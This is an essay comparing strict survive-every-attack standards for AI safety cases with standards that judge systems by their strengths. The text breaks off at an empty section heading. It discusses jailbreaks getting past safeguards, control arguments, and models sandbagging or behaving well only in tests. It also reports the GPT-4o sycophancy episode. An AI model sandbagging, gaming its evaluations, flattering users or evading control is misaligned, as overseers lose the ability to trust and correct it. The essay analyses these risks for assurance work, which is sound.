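# Should AI safety cases have to survive every attack when AI systems are judged by their strengths?

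## What a safety case is, and why safety and capability are proved differently

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft. Since 2024, governments and AI companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case is for people who have to make a decision, such as a company board deciding whether to approve a release or a regulator deciding whether to license a reactor. Engineers call building, reviewing and maintaining these arguments "assurance".

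Several of the papers on AI take their definition of a safety case from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* glossary entry defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one operating environment. The ministry's guidance for its own projects, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), adds that the purpose is to document that the identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, so "safe" has never meant free of risk in the field that invented the term.

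### The parts of a safety case

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, lists three elements of such a case: a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The defence definition adds a fourth, the context in which the claim holds. Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to the public and has to show that the chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon.

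The claim might be that the chatbot will not help any user get closer to having such a weapon. The context limits this claim to this version of the model, available only through the company's website, with certain filters running, for the next twelve months. If the company later publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone could run and alter the model outside these conditions, so the case would no longer apply.

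The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that can be checked against evidence. One might be that the model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, or that it has the knowledge but the filters catch the requests. Either way, the argument depends on a threat model, which is a description of who might cause the harm, how, and with what skill, access and resources. The evidence could include test scores, biologists' opinions, and a report from a red team, a group of people or AI systems assigned to make the chatbot or its filters fail.

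A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. If the chatbot fails forty questions about laboratory work, somebody still has to explain why it would also fail to help a person who wants a weapon. Older industries also had trouble making their arguments clear. Rushby quotes three safety engineers who wrote in 1995 that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference the text of industrial safety cases to find the argument.

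The definition also leaves open how safe is safe enough. The two founding papers on safety cases for frontier AI give very different example thresholds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which the risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example threshold of 0.1% over the deployment period for catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. For a one-year deployment, these probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000. Both are only illustrations, but a chatbot could easily meet one threshold and fail the other on the same evidence.

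### Where the practice came from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases for reactor design in the late 1950s, after the 1957 accident at Windscale, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. According to Rushby's history, the wider idea came mainly from a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Offshore oil and gas stayed under older rules until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the industry, and within a decade of their adoption, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. It is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to safety cases. Buhl and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that there is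 little empirical evidence that it works, though most practitioners believe it does.

The explicit argument came later, because of computers. In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on software. Engineers found no good way to fit software into the narrative safety cases they were used to, so they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the goals.

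Clymer and colleagues brought the method to advanced AI in March 2024, and Buhl and colleagues followed in October. That year the UK's AI Safety Institute, or AISI (since renamed the AI Security Institute), made safety cases a research programme. It noted that two developers had already included something similar in their plans. Anthropic had promised "affirmative cases" for its more dangerous future models, and Google DeepMind a "safety case with red team validation". *Safety Cases*, a later AISI report by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, linked the method to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. A framework is a company's general policy on risk, while a safety case concerns one system and must justify the policy and show that the company followed it.

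In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from release to training. It proposes making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", meaning it does not claim to have them yet.

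Some people in assurance do not recognise AI safety cases as their own method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI version comes at the end of development and merely reports that the developer looked for problems and found none. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, with testing only one step among many. The objection matters here because a safety case that relies on testing is limited by what testing can establish.

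### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nothing to stop it.
- Control: the system might be able to, but the measures around it, such as monitoring, prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe, but it behaves as intended consistently enough that it will not.
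- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as AI grows more powerful. An inability argument is the simplest to make, but it stops being true once the system becomes capable enough. A control argument then has to show that neither users nor the AI can get round the restrictions. One worry about trustworthiness arguments is that the users of a popular system may together spend far more time looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards) than its evaluators did. A deference argument depends on the advisers being trustworthy, so it has the same problem.

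### Proved by an example, refuted by an example

In *The verification asymmetry*, Saghir explains the logic with an example from computer security. An attacker can prove that a system has a flaw with one working exploit, but no finite number of failed attacks lets a defender prove that none remain. Logicians call the attacker's kind of claim existential and the defender's universal. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

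For the chatbot, let A be the set of all conversations that the safety case covers, and let H(a) mean that the chatbot gives dangerous help in conversation a. "The chatbot can give dangerous help" is then

∃a ∈ A: H(a)

and "the chatbot will never give dangerous help" is

∀a ∈ A: not H(a).

Each claim is the negation of the other, so a single transcript proves the first and refutes the second. A clean test of ten thousand conversations settles neither claim unless A contains only those conversations.

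The claim that a system has a useful ability is also existential, meaning that one example proves it, so companies find such abilities easy to demonstrate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for giving advanced AI to cyber defenders, who can use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Each weakness they find proves that the system can do this work. No example can prove that the same system will never help an attacker.

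Real capability and safety claims are seldom this clean. A customer wants a chatbot that answers well most of the time, and one brilliant answer does not show that. Safety claims often stop short of "never". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats them as conditional statements rather than absolute guarantees, and in one of its examples the claim is only that a system is at least as safe as the version before it. If a company claims that its filters stop every dangerous request, one jailbreak refutes the claim. If it claims that the yearly chance of the system giving serious help with such a request is below some threshold, one jailbreak is a reason for doubt (assurance engineers call it a defeater), and the reviewer has to work out how much the risk has gone up. I think much of the disagreement about strictness is about which of these two claims a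 developer should have to defend.

### Why inability is hard to prove too

The most common safety argument is itself about capability, so claims don't always divide into capability claims that an example can prove and safety claims that an example can refute. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments as the core of safety cases up to that time, and developers usually make these arguments with capability evaluations, which test what a system can do.

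"This model cannot help make a biological weapon" is a universal claim. It covers every prompt and every way of improving the model's performance, whether through further training on relevant examples, better tools, or scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). Testers use the term "elicitation" for trying to draw out a system's best performance. If they fail to elicit an ability, the model may lack it, or they may not have tried the right thing.

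Clymer and colleagues describe what a full inability argument requires. A red team lists the strategies by which users or the AI itself could do harm, and designs test tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. The model must fail these tasks even after being trained on them, and that training must reliably bring out its abilities. The model must also keep failing for as long as it is in use. Finally, the red team must be about as good as real users and the AI at thinking of harmful strategies. Clymer and colleagues single out this last condition as difficult, since a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task.

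*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, arguing that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit under current methods because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's best. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a real case, Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers do not share. The reviewers wrote arguments for why the safety case might not be good enough. One was that the tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, while DeepMind claimed that the model lacked certain abilities altogether. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests.

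Inability arguments still have value. Saghir describes much of engineering as converting universal claims into bounded ones: an engineer can show that a bridge bears a certain load under certain conditions, though nobody can prove that it will never fall. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues bounds its claims about AI in a similar way. It leaves one margin for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, and another for further training with 10% of the original run's computing power, and it requires a new safety case once either margin is used up. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise recommends that reports of clean test results give the highest rate of harm still compatible with the test, instead of announcing that no harm occurred.

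We can also establish a universal claim by understanding why it must be true. Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers without checking each one, and bridge engineers can rely on physics. In theory, an inability argument could rest on an understanding of how the AI system works. But we understand today's models poorly, and Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, will work for general-purpose neural networks. A safety case for an AI system therefore depends more on testing than one for a bridge would.

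The main difference is between proving that something can happen and proving that it cannot, and claims about capability or safety can require either kind of proof. When a model correctly plans a difficult laboratory procedure, its maker can advertise the result, but the same result may undermine a premise of the maker's inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm.

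### Who has to prove it

Tests rarely prove a universal claim, so the evidence in a safety case will often be inconclusive. The decision then depends heavily on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who must produce evidence and what happens if the evidence does not settle the matter. Suppose a red team spends three weeks on the chatbot and gets nothing dangerous out of it. If the burden is on the company, it cannot release the chatbot until it explains why that result is enough to show safety. If the burden is on the critics, the company may release the chatbot on the same evidence unless somebody demonstrates the danger.

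Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer by assuming that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. Clymer and colleagues keep that burden but would also have outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that reviewers do not hear only from the side that wants to release it. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Their correction of the history is fair, but the worry remains that a developer's own document will leave out inconvenient threat models.

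Companies sometimes adopt a cautious default voluntarily. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that OpenAI had begun by December 2025 to assume that its new models can pose a "high" risk. In August 2026, OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. One reason was preliminary evidence that a model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework. OpenAI acted without proof of danger, but it set the default itself and could change it.

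### Four positions

People who accept this logic still disagree about what to demand. Supporters of a survive-every-attack standard would reject a safety case if any attack within its scope succeeds. Others would judge a system chiefly by what it does well, and count the benefits lost to delay or refusal as a harm. Those who hold an acceptable-risk standard, common among assurance engineers, ask that the remaining risk be below a stated level, or that the benefits and the cost of reducing it further justify accepting it. A fourth group doubts that anyone can yet write a high-assurance safety case for the most capable systems, meaning one that supports high confidence that catastrophe is very unlikely. This group instead asks developers for a risk report, which is a published estimate of the risk that need not conclude the risk is acceptable.

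## The case for requiring safety arguments to survive every attack

The survive-every-attack standard comes from computer security, where engineers assume that somebody will search for the weakest point in whatever they build. Its supporters give four reasons for making the same assumption about AI. An attacker picks the input on which a system does worst, so average behaviour is the wrong thing to measure. When one person has a working attack, others can copy it immediately. Some harms are permanent. The AI itself may also work against the people who oversee it.

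### Accidents and attacks

The usual contrast between safety and security goes back to *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), a paper about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol of two to five messages looks easy to get right, yet researchers kept finding flaws in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham blamed the presence of a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. In their terms, most engineers program "Murphy's computer", on which anything that can go wrong eventually will, while security engineers program "Satan's computer", which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson later wrote that safety deals with Murphy's Law and security with Satan's Law. In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*,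 the security technologist Bruce Schneier adds that an adversary causes such failures again and again, whereas random faults come only by chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts numbers on the difference in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. There are then 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, the chance that a random input is one of them is

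10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300

An attacker who understands the program does not search at random, so they may find a bad input that random testing would not find before the end of the universe, even at a billion inputs a second.

Chatbots have the same problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its public release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

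Attackers also undermine the usual calculation for backup systems, which assumes that safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each fail at most once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that this reasoning could apply to several models screening the same inputs for malicious requests. But an attacker looks for one trick that defeats every safeguard at once. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security professional ridicules the idea of protecting a password file with seven keys hidden in different places, because anyone who has stolen the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly and can then get the other five.

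People can also copy attacks, which makes this worse. Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, observes that devising an attack may take money and secret information, but somebody can then package it so that virtually anyone can launch it. A developer therefore cannot count only the people skilled enough to discover a jailbreak, because one of them may publish it. However, a company that runs its own chatbot can block a known jailbreak for all users at once, though not in copies of the model that people have downloaded.

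### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send to the company for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. People with a security mindset look at a system and see how someone could misuse it.

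Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia", and thinks it is only the easier half of the skill. The harder half is removing the assumptions the defence depends on. A paranoid programmer worries that somebody will steal the file of users' passwords, so he hides it, encrypts it and hides the key. The system can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may trick it into doing so. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that can be used to check the password but not to recover it. The system then stays secure even if an attacker reads the file.

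Yudkowsky says a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, which is close to what assurance engineers call a safety case. He wants that story to have as few assumptions as possible, and he applies the same rule to AI. If an AI would hurt people after improving itself fast enough, he thinks its builders should make it stop after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it will improve.

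This way of thinking counts against inability arguments. Yudkowsky says that if an AI would do harm given enough power, its builders have made something that is in a sense already trying to hurt them and failing only because it lacks the ability. Unlike an outside attacker, the AI also takes part in its own tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a deceptive system could recognise features that occur only in the test environment and behave well there, and that this is hard to rule out by experiment.

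Schneier himself has warned against taking the habit of imagining attacks too far. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he recalls a panel at which security leaders described their nightmare scenarios. He told them his own was that people would keep talking about such scenarios. An engineer who can imagine an attack still has to ask how likely it is and what preventing it would cost.

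### When there may be no second try

Software companies survive most attacks by fixing the flaw afterwards. Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that this will not work for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to fix it.

His examples come from engineering and war. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could update its software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA lost it. A later probe, Mars Observer, disappeared three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours had built up in its pipes over eleven months in zero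 gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

Yudkowsky says people can test AI safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then have to rely on those methods with systems that could. Nobody would trust a man with a billion dollars just because he had looked after ten, since he can tell which sum is worth stealing. A capable AI could likewise tell whether it had a real chance of taking over.

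Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker cannot learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. So the lack of a second try makes a mistake more serious, but it does not show that one is likely.

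Others think developers can learn a good deal beforehand. In a collection of quotations posted in reply to *Irretrievability*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but says they can still learn something from earlier failures. Another researcher, Sam Marks, expects that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct the problem.

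Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier attempts, but thinks they may learn the wrong things. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, based on the lessons of the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its generals expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and the Germans invaded through it in 1940. The disagreement is therefore about how well lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and stories about wars and spacecraft cannot settle that. A safety case that relies on such lessons should include reasons and evidence that they carry over. The argument applies only to disasters that end all chance of recovery, so it does not justify holding a chatbot to the same standard for rudeness.

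### Three readings of the standard

"Survives every attack" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

On the strictest reading, no possible attack succeeds. In the notation of the previous section, this is the claim

∀a ∈ A: not H(a)

where A now contains everything that anyone could send to the chatbot or do to the computers that run it. Nobody can test every member of so large a set, so the developer needs a proof that covers all of A, or a design that makes the harm impossible, along with evidence that the real system matches the one in the proof.

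A more modest claim is that no attack by a specified adversary with a specified budget will succeed. The adversary might be a trained biologist with six months, $50,000 and no inside access. Similarly, cryptographers usually claim that the best known attack on a cipher needs more computing power than any realistic attacker has, not that the cipher is unbreakable. To support its claim, the developer would need a threat model that justifies the choice of adversary, a red team with at least that adversary's skill, access and time, and a reason to think that the red team did not miss an attack that works. Because people copy attacks, the developer should base the budget on the most capable person who might publish one, and revise it whenever better tools reduce the time or money an attack takes.

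The standard can also mean that every objection reviewers raise has been answered. The evidence for this is a record of each objection, the developer's answer and the reviewers' verdict, along with grounds for thinking that the reviewers were competent, independent and well informed. This reading concerns the argument more than the system, so a dangerous chatbot passes if nobody thinks of the right objection, and a safe one fails if somebody raises a doubt that no available evidence can remove, such as the possibility that the model deliberately did badly on its tests.

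All three readings depend on a definition of failure. David Manheim, a risk researcher, argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that language models do not have one. An engineer can rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and range of temperatures, and the rod fails if it bends too far under those conditions. A red team can check a language model for known problems, but there is no agreed standard for deciding whether the model passes or fails. Manheim concludes that without such a standard, checking a model's safety is "meaningless".

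Several readers thought this went too far. One replied that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard for it exists. Another said that people can recognise some dangers without a written definition, so a red team's failure to get GPT-4 to do anything dangerous was still evidence. Manheim then narrowed the claim, saying that nobody can call a system safe in some respect without being able to say what would count as unsafe in that respect. This version seems right, and it matters most under a strict standard. Without a definition of H, a critic can call any awkward answer a successful attack, and the developer can deny that any answer was one.

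### Meeting the strictest reading by proof

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, an approach that uses mathematics to get high assurance. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check the certificate. The certificate may prove that the AI never violates the specification or put an upper limit on the probability that it does.

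One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model covers how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen. For each order, the system would have to verify that the risk stays below a conservative limit.

They rank verification methods from level 0 to level 10, with automated red teaming at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour is unexamined. They see a precedent in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

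Safety is much harder to specify for chatbots than for DNA machines, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. A simpler measure used in place of harm might work in ordinary use but fail once a capable AI optimised against it.

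### The model and the world

The best-known objection is that such a proof covers only a model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Its guarantee covered only whether the onboard software would run as designed, not whether the craft would land safely or whether a faulty transistor would stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling.

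A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much can depend on the world model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system should then meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this guarantees only about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake. Guaranteeing 99.9% over the same thousand steps requires the chance of error at each step to be about one in a million.

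Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields only a weak guarantee. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate models of the world must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third reply is the strongest. The second shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could read and check it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them.

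Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model does not have to be exact as long as its predictions are true. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the system is safe at any temperature below 50. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a more cautious controller when they differ. This works well where engineers know which quantities matter, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who looks for one they left out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

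Mathematics may also limit what can be verified. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every sound formal system has cases it cannot certify, however much computing power is available, because they contain more information than the system can handle. This rules out a universal verifier, but developers could still choose systems simple enough to verify.

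Even people who want extreme caution disagree about proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to look for proofs that an AI is safe, but Yudkowsky says in a footnote to *Irretrievability* that mathematics cannot prove this, even in principle. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

### Since AI began writing proofs

One of the main objections used to be the amount of labour required. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialised labour, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. That has now happened for some kinds of software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes using its model Claude, with the formal methods company Theorem, to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source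 libraries. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs came to 180 million lines.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that the core of a proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof, rejects an incorrect proof whoever wrote it. People could therefore use an AI's proofs without relying on its honesty, which partly answers the worry about an AI that works against its overseers. The paper also warns against letting AI write both the proofs and the specifications without careful review.

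Proofs have become easier to produce, and Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Mathematicians face a similar problem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. They also report that the formal version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, written in the proof language Lean, does not correspond to the written one. A mismatch like this means that the computer checked a different argument from the one people read, though it does not make the formal theorem false. Safety requirements also start out in ordinary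 language, and "dangerous help" is much vaguer than most mathematics.

The new proofs answer the objection about cost much better than the one about the world model. The 123 libraries are conventional software, for which engineers can write down many security properties exactly. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a chatbot not to help a terrorist. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which employed Dalrymple when the 2024 paper came out, is now giving £22 million through its *Safeguarded AI* programme to eight projects with similar targets. They will test whether AI can help prove the correctness of production-grade software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents. Proof may therefore help control arguments first. A developer might prove that an AI cannot escape through the code of the software confining it, even if nobody can prove much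 about the AI itself.

### Could anything pass?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, made a broader objection in a comment on the paper by Clymer and colleagues. He expected AI companies to fail to produce a comprehensive safety case, but thought this would reflect the method more than AI, because an airtight case would also be very hard to make about computer security or financial fraud. He worried that people concerned about AI risk liked the method because it put AI development at a disadvantage, which seemed to him "slightly underhanded". He also doubted that drawing up a safety case would help anyone think about such messy questions.

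Clymer agreed that engineers do not usually write safety cases for security, and gave Anderson's contrast between Murphy's Law and Satan's Law as the main reason. He guessed that most of the evidence for AI safety would be that capable people had tried hard to find a way for things to go wrong and failed. That was partly why he wanted a separate risk case from outside experts. He still thought that listing claims and assumptions would make them clearer, because doing so had often shown him that his own intuitions were wrong. Feakins and colleagues, who criticise much of the AI work, likewise describe safety cases as structured frameworks for thinking about a system's safety.

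Clymer's reply gives good reasons to ask developers to answer every objection that reviewers raise, but it does not show that anyone could rule out every possible attack. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that companies probably won't manage even high assurance for very powerful systems. Habryka is also right about ordinary software. People use it every day without an airtight case, partly because they can usually recover when it fails.

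For systems whose failure could be permanent, Yudkowsky would accept that nobody can make a safety argument that survives every attack. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a highly contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because nobody understands ageing well enough to begin. People who followed NASA's process would mostly learn that their virus was not safe and that they should not release it.

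## The case for judging systems by what they do well

People who want to base the release of an AI system on its strengths rarely deny that it has weaknesses. They argue that refusing or delaying a useful system also does harm, and that a standard based only on resistance to attacks leaves this harm out.

### What delay costs

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the case bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and worries far more about AI risk than Andreessen does, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would hold back at least five years of ordinary medical progress.

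The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and his models often favour accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. Someone who also cares about future generations would be much more cautious, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay would do them little harm. Bostrom's models also often recommend a short pause between reaching the capability and fully deploying it, so his argument doesn't justify companies skipping their final checks.

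The argument that delay does harm is weaker for one product than for the whole field. A new drug still has to go through trials, so releasing a chatbot three months late may not delay the drug by three months, and researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Anyone who makes this argument should say what people could do with the new system that they cannot do with existing ones. The acceptable-risk standard then requires weighing that benefit against the possible losses.

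Computer security is a better example, because attackers will not wait. OpenAI's case for giving advanced AI to cyber defenders is strongest if criminals and hostile governments will soon have similar models anyway, since holding a model back would then mainly handicap the defenders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues more generally in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. This optimism is selective, since it depends on who gains most from a strength. It also gives companies a reason to let defenders use a powerful model before everyone else.

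### Learning from use

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against demanding proof of safety in advance. If nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm, people cannot learn from small mistakes. They also have to live with old dangers that a new technology might have removed.

OpenAI's version of this idea, iterative deployment, is to release increasingly capable systems and use what it learns from each to make the next one safer. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, explains that when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one leap, so it treated weak systems with great caution as practice. It now expects gradual progress and thinks the best way to prepare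 for the next system is to learn from the current one.

A mistake by OpenAI shows that wide use can reveal problems that formal tests miss, but also that a developer can set aside a warning because people like its product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in tests and that users in a small trial had liked it, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, began withdrawing it within days, and later said it had made the wrong decision.

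Iterative deployment works if somebody notices the harm, the company can reverse it, and the people affected can bear it in the meantime. A company can withdraw a chatbot update within days, but it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded, and nobody would survive to learn from the failure Yudkowsky fears.

### Asking critics to show the harm

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Some laws put a similar burden of proof on the government. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more moderate in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone understands AI's catastrophic risks well enough to justify drastic restrictions, and would rather make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

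Under this default, critics may need access that only the developer can give before they can show that a new system is harmful. The case for release then rests mostly on the system's strengths, so it matters how companies and researchers measure them.

### Average scores and best attempts

The simplest measure is an average. A tester gives a model several hundred tasks and reports the share it completes. Another method is to let the model try each task several times. The measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k counts it only if all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

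pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a model that succeeds 30% of the time and gets ten tries,

pass@10 = 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

pass^10 = 0.3^10 ≈ 0.0006%

So the same model looks nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the measure. The first figure is useful to someone who wants one good logo out of ten drafts, while a bank that wants the model to make ten payments without a mistake needs the second.

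In practice the gap is usually smaller, because some tasks are harder than others. Chen, Tworek and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, solved 28.8% of a set of problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. If all the problems had been equally hard, a hundred attempts would have solved nearly all of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, reported a similar pattern for GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Taken at face value, this means that extra attempts could not raise its score much above two-thirds, and requiring repeated success could not lower it much below one-third.

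Testers can also raise a score through elicitation. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the scaffold that suits it, and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a customer who uses the model with a different scaffold may get worse results. When METR (2026) compared its old and new testing software on five models, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

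### Agents that cannot repeat their successes

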